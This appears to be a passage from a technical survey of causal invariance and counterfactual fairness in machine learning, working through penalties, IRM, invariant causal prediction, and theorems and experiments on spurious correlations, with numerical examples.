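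When the model learned its own representation from images, a general penalty on changes in that representation did not work as well. It reduced the measured effect of context by 20% in one setting and by 46–47% in another, but made the predictions less accurate. In the first setting, the effect of context showed no reduction once the researchers converted the predictions back into pixels. They traced the problem to a mismatch between distances in the representation and distances in the physical world. Two directions in the representation accounted for about 99.8% of the physical error, but the penalty treated all directions alike, so a model can lower it by becoming stable in directions that contribute little to that error.

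The two settings are not directly comparable, and both used artificial nuisances. Still, the explanation applies to any penalty on an internal representation. It is safer to penalise changes in the final prediction, or in quantities whose meaning is known.

Resani and Shi also found that a model's sensitivity to context depends on how it uses pairs. They ran a simulated robot twice from the same saved state with different actions, and trained one model to predict the difference between the outcomes. They trained a second model on the same data but treated the two runs as separate examples. The first model's predictions of an action's effect were about 66% less sensitive to context, because whatever the two runs share cancels out in the difference. Training on differences from the start raised the ordinary prediction error by just over 50%, but fine-tuning an existing model on them changed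 that error by only −4% to +2%.

### Testing a trained model on generated images

Edited inputs can also show whether training has worked. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) proposes such a test for medical classifiers. For each chest X-ray, an image generator produces 16 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages between 20 and 90. The evaluator measures the classifier's average error over these versions and how often its decision changes.

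To see whether the test detects bias, the researchers removed most of the ill men and healthy women from the training data, then trained classifiers to recognise fluid around the lungs. On an ordinary test set, the classifier trained on the most biased data had an error of 0.443, against 0.444 for one trained on all the data, so the ordinary test did not reveal the bias. Averaged over the generated versions, their errors were 0.699 and 0.594 respectively.

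The rate of changed decisions is harder to interpret. In a test on X-rays from another source, changing age and sex altered 14.3% of decisions by the classifier trained on all the data and 15.8% of decisions by the one trained on the most sex-biased data. Some of the 14.3% may come from flaws in the generated images, so the paper recommends validating the generator separately. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing classifiers than for deciding whether any one of them is invariant. A developer who has also trained the classifier on images from the same generator should test it with a different generator, since the classifier may have learned the first one's quirks.

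### Noisy, indirect and missing nuisance labels

All these penalties depend on the record of Z, and records contain mistakes. Suppose Z is 0 or 1, both values are equally common, and a share e of the recorded values are wrong at random. The difference between the two groups' distributions of predictions is then multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% errors, the measured MMD is 80% of its true value. Random errors weaken the marginal penalty without changing its target, so a developer can compensate with a larger λ.

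The damage is greater when one combination of label and nuisance is rare. In the bird images, only 10% of the gulls are on land. If 10% of the recorded backgrounds are wrong, half the gulls recorded as being on land are really on water, and the measured difference among gulls falls to about 49% of the true one. Reweighting also works less well, because it gives large weights to many of the misrecorded images. After reweighting by the faulty record, about 74% of the gulls are still on water, instead of the intended 50%. Makar and colleagues randomly flipped 1% of the labels and backgrounds in their bird data. By the same calculation, 1% errors in the backgrounds leave about 54% of the gulls on water, so their good results are only weak evidence of how well the method works with noisier records.

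The errors in a proxy are systematic. Veitch and colleagues use the star rating as a proxy for a review's sentiment, but a rating also reflects how good the product was. A penalty based on ratings may therefore discourage a model from using comments about quality, even if those comments make a review helpful. A proxy can also miss part of the nuisance factor. In the MNLI test, the proxy for negation was a short list of words, so a model could satisfy the penalty and still rely on negations phrased in other ways.

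If most examples have no record of Z, a developer can compute the prediction error on all the data and the penalty only on the examples that have one. This works if those examples are representative and there are enough of them in each group. In a batch of 1,024 bird images with backgrounds recorded for 2%, about 20 images have a recorded background, and on average only one of those is a gull on land. A conditional penalty estimated from such a batch is mostly noise. A developer with a small labelling budget would do better to find and label the rare combinations than to label images at random.

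Another option is to train a second model to fill in the missing values of Z. This gives every example a label, but the second model's mistakes depend on the image. If it recognises water only when there are waves, it will record calm water as land. Calm water will still be correlated with gulls among the images recorded as land. Comparing the recorded groups cannot separate those images from the ones that do show land. Labelling a few hundred of the filled-in cases by hand would reveal such a pattern before training begins.

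## When an invariant predictor is accurate in a new setting

A model that ignores a nuisance factor loses whatever accuracy that factor adds on data like the training set, but it may be more accurate on other data, as in the review experiments. Whether ignoring the factor is worthwhile depends on how the new setting differs from the training data.

### Which shifts the theory covers

Veitch and colleagues prove their guarantees for pairs of settings that they call causally compatible. Such settings share the same causal graph and label frequencies, and differ only in the confounding or selection that links the label Y to the nuisance Z. For instance, books may be rare in the training data but common on the site that uses the model. Or the training data may include only films with many reviews, while the deployed model has to rate every film.

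Suppose that the label Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that it causes the input. The input reveals a stable feature F, which agrees with Y in 75% of cases in every setting, and the nuisance Z, which agrees with Y in 90% of the training cases. F and Z are independent given Y, and Z does not affect F. When F and Z point to different labels, Z gives odds of 9 to 1 for its label and F gives odds of 3 to 1 against it, so Z's label is still three times as likely. The most accurate predictor on the training data therefore always follows Z and is right 90% of the time. An invariant predictor can use only F and is right 75% of the time.

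If the link reverses, so that Z agrees with Y in only 10% of cases, the predictor that follows Z is 10% accurate and the invariant one is still 75% accurate. If the link never changes, the invariant predictor remains 15 percentage points less accurate than the one that follows Z. A developer who expects either the training link or a full reversal should prefer the invariant predictor if the probability of a reversal is above 0.15/0.80, or about 19%. To estimate that probability, the developer needs some idea of where the association came from.

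The condition on label frequencies also matters, as in the earlier clinic example. If only 10% of the new cases have Y = 1, following F is still 75% accurate, but always predicting 0 would be 90% accurate.

### The best invariant predictor stays the best

Consider the invariant predictor with the lowest error on the training distribution. Veitch and colleagues prove that it also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor in every causally compatible setting, provided that one of these sets of conditions holds:

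1. The label causes the input.
2. The input causes the label, there may be selection but no confounding, and the association between Y and Z is purely spurious.
3. The input causes the label, there may be confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the part of the input unaffected by Z has an additive effect on the label:

Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + h(U) + noise,

where U is the common cause of Y and Z, and the noise averages zero for every value of X_Z^⊥.

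The theorem measures error by squared error or cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities. For both, the best invariant prediction is E[Y | X_Z^⊥], the average label given the part of the input that Z does not affect. The proof therefore only has to show that this average is the same in both settings. In anti-causal data, confounding and selection can be associated with X_Z^⊥ only through Y, so P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) does not change. The label frequencies do not change either, so P(Y | X_Z^⊥) stays the same by Bayes' rule. Essentially the same argument works for the second set of conditions.

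Confounding in the causal direction needs the extra assumption because the common cause helps to determine the label. If its distribution changes, the relation between X_Z^⊥ and Y can change too. Suppose a review's topic T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the type of audience U, also 0 or 1, affects both the reviewer's sentiment and the readers' votes. Let Y = T when U = 0 and Y = 1 − T when U = 1, so the two audiences have opposite tastes. If 10% of the training reviews have U = 1, a predictor that returns T is invariant to sentiment and right 90% of the time. In a setting where 90% of reviews have U = 1, it is right 10% of the time, and the best invariant predictor is 1 − T. The definition allows this shift because the causal graph is the same and half the labels are 1 in both settings.

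Additivity excludes this case. U then adds the same amount to the average label whatever the topic:

E[Y | X_Z^⊥] = g(X_Z^⊥) + E[h(U)].

The averages of g(X_Z^⊥) and Y do not change between settings, so E[h(U)] cannot change either. The assumption is strong for a yes-or-no label. If one audience raises the chance that readers find a dull review helpful from 10% to 30%, it must also raise the chance for a useful review by 20 percentage points, say from 60% to 80%.

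Under any of the three sets of conditions, an invariant predictor's squared error is also the same in every compatible setting. A developer can therefore estimate it using only data like the training data, from a single environment. But the theorem applies only to invariant predictors, and penalizing dependence may not produce one.

### Useful information that invariance discards

The theorem compares the invariant predictor only with other invariant predictors. A predictor that depends on Z may be better in every compatible setting, because invariance also excludes the part of the input tied to both Y and Z.

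This happens in the earlier example where the input is 1 only if Y and Z are both 1. Suppose again that the two labels are equally common. An invariant predictor has to ignore the input, so it is right half the time. A rule that predicts Y to equal the input is right 95% of the time if Z agrees with Y in 90% of cases for each label, and 55% of the time if Z agrees in only 10%. This rule never does worse than the invariant predictor, because in every setting the input is 1 only when Y is 1.

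*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) mentions a medical case with a similar structure. Heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so age influences how the illness shows up in the recording. A classifier that had to be invariant to age could lose signs of illness that are reliable at every hospital.

Veitch and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which this loss does not arise. If the conditions of the first theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, and the training distribution has overlap, then the best invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor over all compatible settings. Overlap means that every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another. The earlier minimax result for predictors based on causes let all the other features vary freely,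 whereas here only the link between Y and Z varies.

The proof shows how to build a setting in which a rival predictor fails. One lists the combinations of Y and Z on which the rival does better than the invariant predictor, swaps the label in each, and selects only cases with the swapped combinations. This selection is permitted because it depends only on Y and Z, and the rival does worse on the selected data. In the example with F and Z, a rival that follows Z does better where Z agrees with Y. The construction keeps only the cases where they disagree, so the rival is always wrong on the selected data.

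Without overlap, the cases needed for this construction might not exist. If every gull in the training distribution is on water and every warbler is on land, no selection from that distribution can produce a gull on land. The worst case over compatible settings then gives no reason to ignore the background, even though gulls are easy to find on land outside the training distribution.

### Equalized odds and equal risk

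Makar and D'Amour show that part of this protection does not require invariance. They call a predictor risk invariant if its average loss is the same in every setting of some family. Their family consists of anti-causal settings that have the same label frequencies and the same process for producing the input from Y and Z, and that differ only in P(Z | Y), for example the share of women among patients with pneumonia.

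Let R_zy be the average loss among cases with nuisance value z and label y. It is the same in every setting of the family. The overall loss in setting t is

R_t = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P_t(z | y) R_zy.

If the predictor satisfies equalized odds, its predictions for cases with a given label have the same distribution for every value of Z, so R_0y = R_1y. Changing the weights P_t(z | y) then has no effect on the total.

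This argument uses no counterfactuals, so it also covers predictors that satisfy equalized odds only because different effects cancel out. For example, the earlier film classifier that relied on subgenre stays 70% accurate however ratings vary with genre, even though changing a film's genre might change the prediction for half the reviews. If a developer cares only about shifts of this kind, the difference between independence and invariance doesn't matter. It does matter if slapstick goes out of fashion, because that changes the relation between subgenre and rating within comedies, and therefore the terms R_zy.

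A constant predictor also has equal loss across settings, so equal loss does not guarantee low loss. Makar and D'Amour therefore look for the best risk-invariant predictor. They assume that everything the label contributes to the input can be recovered from the input without knowing Z, which they find plausible when the label is pneumonia and Z is sex. Under this assumption, the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies equalized odds. Like a perfect classifier, it violates demographic parity whenever label frequencies differ between groups. It is usually less accurate on the training distribution than an unconstrained predictor, for the same reason that a predictor that follows F scores lower than one that follows Z.

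They tested this on the earlier task of detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, again with sex as the nuisance. In the training data, 90% of patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. Across six test sets, these shares ranged from 10% to 95%. An ordinary neural network did best on data like the training set, but its performance fell quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. A network trained with both the weights and the marginal penalty did worse than the ordinary network on data like the training set, but did best on the test sets least like it. Using the marginal penalty without the weights made the network use sex in the opposite direction.

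Methods that came closer to equalized odds also had a smaller gap between their highest and lowest loss across the test sets. There was no such pattern for demographic parity. These results agree with the theory, but they come from four training methods on one data set, in which the researchers had created the association.

The conditional penalty left some dependence on sex. Its value on the training data predicted its value on new data poorly, which supports the earlier suspicion about small groups within each batch. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the conditional penalty on training and validation data in advance. If the two values differ a lot, the reweighted version may be the better choice.

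### When the target is free of bias

Anthis and Veitch make a stronger claim for counterfactual fairness. They consider biased training data and a target population without the bias. They prove that the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest training error also has the lowest target error of any predictor, fair or unfair, in two situations:

- the bias comes from selection on the label, and the label frequencies are the same in the training data and the target;
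- the bias comes from selection on the predictors.

The assumptions about the protected attribute A are the same as for the paper's other results. In the target setting, A and the features it affects then carry no information about the label beyond what is in X_A^⊥, the part of the record unaffected by A, so using them cannot make an unfair predictor more accurate. In the example with F and Z, this corresponds to a setting where Z agrees with Y half the time, so the best possible score is 75%.

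The theorem does not cover measurement error, where the training data contain recorded labels that may differ from the true ones. Any predictor's accuracy on the true labels then depends on how the errors arose.

Anthis and Veitch's averaging predictor combines the outputs of an ordinary model f, trained on both X and A:

f_CF(x) = P(A = 1) f(x, 1) + P(A = 0) f(x, 0).

If the association is purely spurious, f depends on x only through the part unaffected by A, so the average is counterfactually fair. No one has to work out what x would have been under another value of A.

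The shortcut can fail if the association is not purely spurious. The car insurer's regression on car colour and race, 2X − 2A, was already fair. Averaging it over A = 1 and A = −1 while keeping X fixed gives 2X. For drivers of average aggression, the averaged predictor gives 2 in one group and −2 in the other, although the true value is 0 for both. The error arises because the insurer can infer aggression from car colour only if it knows the driver's race.

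Anthis and Veitch also measured accuracy in their experiment on the census income data. To make the simulated attribute affect the features, they changed the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8 in one of two equal-sized groups. They used the resulting data as the target and the three biased versions as training sets. The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary model, the fair model and a model trained on the target.

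| Source of bias | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, target | Fair, target | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.8283 | 0.7695 | 0.8031 | 0.8204 | 0.8674 |
| Selection on the label | 0.8771 | 0.8610 | 0.8566 | 0.8663 | 0.8655 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.8659 | 0.8658 | 0.8700 | 0.8699 | 0.8680 |

On the target, the fair predictor gained 1.7 percentage points under measurement error and 1.0 under selection on the label. The gain was largest under measurement error, which the theorem does not cover, but the fair predictor still scored 4.7 points below the model trained on the target. Under selection on the label, the fair predictor did as well as the model trained on the target, but so did a model trained without A, which scored 0.8652.

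Selection on predictors made no difference because, under the causal graph, the label is independent of A given X_A^⊥ even in the biased data, so A does not help an ordinary model predict the label. Overall the gains are small, and because both the attribute and the biases were artificial, they are weak evidence of how much fairness would improve accuracy on real data.

### When the target is the population as it is

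If nothing shifts, fairness can reduce accuracy but not improve it. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) derives the smallest possible loss of accuracy. Under the paper's assumptions, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor averages the best unconstrained predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual records. Unlike Anthis and Veitch's shortcut, this method changes X along with A, so it requires a causal model. For the car insurer, every version of a driver's record gives the prediction 2U, where U is the driver's aggression, so the average is also 2U.

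The added error depends mainly on how strongly the label depends on A. For the insurer it is zero. In the example of predicted arrests, the average of 3U + 1 and 3U − 1 is 3U, so the added error is the mean squared error of 1 calculated earlier. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also measures error above the unconstrained optimum, and gives a formula for the fair regression that minimises it when predictions are bounded and vary continuously.

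Nilforoshan and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that counterfactual fairness can have severe downsides when predictions lead to decisions. Their main example is a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. The stakeholders all want more graduates and may also want more diversity, but they weigh the two differently. For almost every distribution of applicants, in a measure-theoretic sense, every counterfactually fair policy is worse for all these stakeholders than some other policy that admits no more students. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, alternative policies produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

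The fair policy in that simulation was a lottery. The college knew only each applicant's race and test score, and an applicant with any given score might have had any other score had their race been different. Fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, this average can equal the maximum only if everyone in the other group also has that chance. Everyone in the applicant's own group must then have it too, because their chances must equal averages over the other group.

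The argument fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same constant. The college could then use group cutoffs that differ by that constant. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, in line with Fawkes and Evans's result for discrete models.

These findings do not contradict Anthis and Veitch, because the two papers judge predictors on different targets. Anthis and Veitch ask how accurate a predictor is in a population without the selection that distorted the training data, and they assume that the protected attribute has no effect on the true label. In the college example, race affects schooling, schooling affects preparation, and preparation affects who graduates. These effects remain when the college applies its policy, so the information that fairness removes would still have helped to predict graduation. In terms of F and Z, Nilforoshan and colleagues judge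 predictors where Z still agrees with Y in 90% of cases.

A developer can therefore expect fairness to improve accuracy if the association comes from how the data were collected and will be absent when the model is used. If it comes from unequal schooling, the college has to decide whether fairness is worth the loss of accuracy. The stakeholders in the theorem care only about graduates and diversity. Someone who also believes that applicants are entitled to the treatment they would have received if they were of another race might accept fewer graduates to provide it.

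## Using several environments when the nuisance is not named

The penalties described so far require a record of Z, or of a proxy for it, for some of the training examples. A developer who cannot name the nuisance may still know which source, or environment, each example came from, such as the hospital that took an X-ray. If a feature's link with the label differs between environments, it may well differ in a new one, so a model should not rely on that feature. The developer does not have to identify the feature or explain why its link varies.

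### What pooling the data destroys

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with photographs of cows, mostly on green pasture, and camels, mostly in deserts. A classifier can do well on these photographs by relying on the landscape, but then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Suppose a developer has the same number of photographs from each of two countries, and half of each set shows cows and half shows camels. A model can use two features, the animal's shape and the background. The shape matches the label in 80% of the photographs from each country. The background matches the label (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 90% of the photographs from one country and 70% of those from the other. Shape and background are independent given the label.

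| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only the shape matches | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Only the background matches | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither matches | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The pooled figures would be the same if the background were the stable feature and the shape the varying one. An algorithm that sees only pooled data therefore cannot tell which feature is stable, however many photographs it has. With the country labels it can, because the figure for shape is 80% in both countries, while the figure for background is 90% in one and 70% in the other.

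Relying partly on each feature does not help much. In a third country where the background matches the label in only 20% of photographs, a classifier that uses the features when they agree and picks a label at random when they don't is right half the time. One that uses only the shape is right 80% of the time.

Developers often discard this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits used to build MNIST, a standard data set, came from different writers under different conditions, and that its creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

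Environment labels help only if the correlation between the nuisance and the class label differs across environments. If the background had matched the class label in 80% of photographs from both countries, it would have looked as stable as the shape.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the comparison between environments into a statistical procedure for finding the causes of a label. It relies on the stable relation, described earlier, between a label and the complete set of its direct causes. The procedure has four steps:

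1. List every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the label has the same relation to those features in every environment. In a fast linear version, one fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.
3. Keep each subset that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
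4. Report only the features that belong to every subset kept.

With probability at least 1 − α, every reported feature is a true cause. This is because the complete set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, it is one of the kept subsets, so it contains every feature common to all of them. The guarantee depends only on this one test, so there is no need to correct for the large number of subsets tested.

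The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the environments. The main conditions are that nothing intervenes on the label itself and, in the basic version, that no hidden common cause affects the label.

The procedure achieves this guarantee by being cautious, so it can miss causes. In the cow example, the test would keep the subset containing only the shape and reject the two that contain the background. It would also keep the empty subset, because half the photographs in each country show cows. The empty subset has no features, so the procedure reports nothing. This is reasonable if the animal determines both its shape and where it lives, because the label then has no causes among the features. But the procedure would also report nothing if the shape did cause the label and the countries differed only in their backgrounds.

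The procedure can identify a cause only if the distribution of the label also differs between environments. Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that deleted genes in yeast. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in samples with a deletion than in ordinary ones, so the test rejects the empty subset. The difference is no longer significant after accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W. The procedure would report YPL273W as a cause if every other subset that passes also includes it.

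With a single environment, the empty subset is always invariant, so the procedure identifies no causes. Merging environments gives each test more data but can only reduce the set of causes that the data could identify. The number of subsets is also an obstacle, since thirty features have more than a billion. An image has many thousands of pixels, and none of them causes the label on its own.

### Invariant risk minimization

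Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn its own features from raw inputs such as pixels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The objective is to minimise

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ),

subject to the constraint that, for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss in e than w does.

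If the features include the background, the best classifier in a country where the background matches the label 90% of the time differs from the best one in a country where it matches 70% of the time. No single classifier w is best in both, so the representation has to drop the background. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that cases with the same features must have the same average label in every environment.

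Searching for a representation while solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment is difficult. The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor and multiplies its output by a number w, fixed at 1. It minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss in any of them.

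In the cow example, a cow, a cow-like shape and grass are each coded as 1, and a camel, a camel-like shape and sand as −1. The loss is half the squared error. On the pooled data, the best prediction from the background alone is 0.6 times the background. The best multiple is 0.8 in the country with 90% agreement and 0.4 in the other, so the derivatives are −0.12 and 0.12, and the penalty is positive. For 0.6 times the shape, both derivatives are zero.

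IRM can also handle some changes that invariant causal prediction cannot. Suppose the label noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The residuals then differ between environments even for the true causes, so a test for equal residuals would reject those causes. IRM can keep them because it requires only that the average label, given those causes, be the same in each environment.

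Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a task they built from images of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is below 5, but they flipped 25% of labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
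|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 recovered most of the accuracy lost because of colour, without colour being specified as the nuisance. However, the task was very favourable because it had a single artificial nuisance whose link with the label differed clearly between the training environments.

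### A penalty that can miss the invariant predictor

A small change to this task makes IRMv1 perform worse than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two features, the digit class D and the colour K, each equal to 1 or −1. Let D match the label in 90% of cases in every environment, and let K match it in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other.

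Consider predictions of the form aD + bK, and let c be the average product of colour and label in an environment, which is 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. The derivative in the penalty is

a² + b² − 0.8a + bc(1.6a − 1).

The penalty has to be zero for both values of c. One solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0, which ignores the colour. Another is a = 0.625 and b ≈ 0.33, because 1.6a − 1 is then zero and c drops out. The second predictor uses the colour, yet its penalty is zero for every c, so adding more environments of this kind would not rule it out.

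The table gives half the mean squared error of the exact solutions, with a test environment where the colour matches the label in 10% of cases.

| Predictor | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, derivative constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

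The derivative constraint selects the predictor that uses colour because its training loss is lower. The original constraint rules that predictor out because, when the digit points to 1 and the colour to −1, it predicts 0.29 in both environments, although the average label in such cases is 0.38 in one and 0.50 in the other. The single derivative does not detect these errors because the predictor is slightly too confident when the two features agree, and the errors cancel.

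By the same algebra, the unwanted solution exists only if the stable feature matches the label in more than about 85% of cases. In the original Colored MNIST it matches in 75%, so the derivative constraint gives the right answer under squared error. The method's best-known success therefore depended partly on the amount of label noise.

Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is very fragile to sampling. A predictor that is exactly invariant across the underlying distributions is usually not exactly invariant across finite samples from them, so a strict invariance constraint is hard to apply.

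### How many environments are enough

Even the original constraint can allow a nuisance if there are too few environments. Suppose two background features both depend on the label Y, again written as 1 or −1, with independent noise of variance 1. Their averages are Y and 3Y in one country, and 3Y and Y in another. Each feature is unstable on its own, but their sum has average 4Y and variance 2 in both countries, so it looks stable. A classifier may use the sum, and will then be wrong most of the time in a country where both links are reversed. Adding a training country where both averages equal Y shows that the sum is unstable, because its average there is 2Y. No other weighted combination of the two features has the same average in all three countries.

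Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version. In their model, the label produces some features whose distribution given the label is the same everywhere and d others whose distribution varies. The input is a function of all of them, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment. If that function is linear, then, apart from degenerate cases:

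- with more than d environments, any informative linear representation that satisfies the constraint uses only the stable features;
- with d environments or fewer, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses varying features and has a lower training error than the best predictor without them.

Colored MNIST has one varying feature and two training environments, so it is above this threshold. A collection of photographs may have hundreds of varying features but come from only a few places, which would put it below the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, below the threshold, a predictor can satisfy the constraint using only varying features and have lower error than the best invariant predictor in every environment where the combined varying features are informative enough.

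Their result for non-linear models is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs typical of the training environments, and all the features on other inputs. In high dimensions, almost every training example is typical, so the penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, almost no input is typical, so the predictor behaves like an ordinary model. If the links have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong in more than about 97% of cases. This proves that a predictor can have a low penalty and still fail in a new environment, but not that training would find such a contrived predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments, and leave a theory of the non-linear case to future work.

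### Which invariance suits which shift

IRM requires the relation from features to label to be stable across environments. Other methods require the features to have the same distribution in every environment, either overall or only among cases with the same label. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, observe that these requirements often contradict one another and work out what should be stable under different causal structures.

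They assume that an unknown nuisance Z affects the input but not the label Y, and that Z and Y share a hidden common cause. The environments differ only in the distribution of that common cause. The goal, as before, is counterfactual invariance to Z, so a model should use only X_Z^⊥, the part of the input that Z does not affect. They prove that only three families of causal graph satisfy these assumptions.

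| Structure | Example | Stable across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | An eye disease shapes a photograph of the retina, and so does the lighting | P(X_Z^⊥ given Y) |
| Confounded outcome | A reviewer's mood affects the text and is associated with readers' votes | P(X_Z^⊥) |
| Confounded descendant | Medical tests measure causes and effects of a disease | P(Y given X_Z^⊥) |

The three rows correspond to equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration, with the environment in place of Z. For anti-causal data, a developer would therefore use the conditional penalty, which then needs only a record of which environment each example came from.

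IRM and invariant causal prediction suit the last row, where X_Z^⊥ consists of the label's direct causes, but they can fail on anti-causal data. In the earlier clinic example, the illness produced the symptom equally often at every clinic, but the chance that a patient with the symptom was ill depended on how common the illness was at that clinic. A method that requires a stable P(Y given features) would therefore discard this reliable symptom.

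The opposite mistake is also possible. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching distributions among cases with the same label could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment, but would fail if the mix changed. The developer still has to judge how the data arose. Even meeting the right condition doesn't establish invariance, for the same reasons as when Z is recorded. In the background example, the sum of the two features has the same distribution given the label in both countries, so it would also pass the anti-causal test.

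### When nobody recorded the environments

Data sets often include other details about collection, such as the camera or the region. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses these details as noisy stand-ins for environments when choosing which images to label. Photographs of birds from Portugal and Spain may contain much the same species in the same settings, while those from Iceland differ. The method chooses sources where the model is most uncertain on average, since these are more likely to break the pattern it has learned, instead of sampling equally from every source.

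Noisy stand-ins for the environment labels weaken the signal by making the environments look more alike. In the cow example, if a quarter of the photographs from each country carry the other country's label, the background appears to match the animal in 85% and 75% of cases instead of 90% and 70%. If half the labels are wrong, the two groups are identical and provide no more information than the pooled data.

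A developer can also create environments by splitting a single data set. Peters and colleagues show that invariant causal prediction keeps its guarantee if one splits the data by a variable that the label does not affect, such as one determined before the label. A hospital could split its records by year of admission, but not by length of stay if the diagnosis affects that. The guarantee only limits false claims about causes, so the method may still identify no causes if the split is too uninformative.

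*Environment inference* means constructing the groups from the data. A simple version is to train an ordinary classifier and treat the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong as two environments. On the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the colour matches the label in 85% of cases and the digit in 75%, so the classifier relies on the colour. The colour therefore always matches the label among the cases it gets right and never among the others. If digit and colour are independent given the label, the digit matches the label in 75% of cases in both environments, so only the digit looks stable.

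With the numbers from Kamath and colleagues, the same procedure picks the wrong feature. The digit matches the label in 90% of cases and the colour in 77.5%, so the classifier follows the digit. The split then makes the digit look completely unstable, while the colour matches the label in 77.5% of cases in each group. The procedure therefore depends on an ordinary model relying mainly on the nuisance. The pooled data cannot confirm this, and in the cow example the features are equally strong, so nothing leads the classifier to follow one over the other.

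Another hope is to separate the input into its underlying factors without any labels, and decide afterwards which ones to ignore. Without further assumptions this is impossible too. Let Z_1 and Z_2 be independent factors, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

A = (Z_1 + Z_2)/√2 and B = (Z_1 − Z_2)/√2.

A and B are also independent and normal with variance 1, and one can compute Z_1 and Z_2 from them. A model that describes the images in terms of A and B therefore fits exactly as well as one that uses the true factors. But if Z_1 is the lighting and Z_2 the shape of the animal, A and B each mix the two, so ignoring either one would not make a classifier insensitive to lighting. The same argument applies to any independent factors with continuous distributions, because one can convert each to a normal variable, mix them as above and convert the results back.

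Data from a second environment can distinguish Z_1 and Z_2 from A and B. If the variance of Z_1 rises to 2 there while that of Z_2 stays at 1, A and B are no longer independent (their covariance is 0.5), but Z_1 and Z_2 still are. Restrictions on how the factors combine can also help, but they need justification.

### Possible with enough data, but perhaps not in reasonable time

Even when the data determine the invariant features, finding them may take too long. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for a constructed example in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, conditional on an unproved assumption. In their data, the label depends on one hidden combination of a few features, and another feature is correlated with the label with a strength that differs between environments. Exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a moderate number of samples. Under the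 assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can find it even approximately from that many samples. The construction needs only two environments.

Zhou and colleagues assume that data with such a hidden combination exist, that a fast program can generate them without knowing the combination, and that recovering it is hard. They motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, which starts with a random network in which each pair of points is linked with probability one half. A small group of points is then chosen, and all its members are linked to one another. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the group if its size is sufficiently far below the square root of the number of points in the network. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from this conjecture,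 and they describe their result as worst-case.

The theorem is also less about removing nuisances than the paper's title suggests. In the construction, the spurious feature is a separate input whose covariance with the label changes between environments, so a developer could spot and delete it. Finding the weak combination that predicts the label is the difficult part, and it would be just as hard without the spurious feature.

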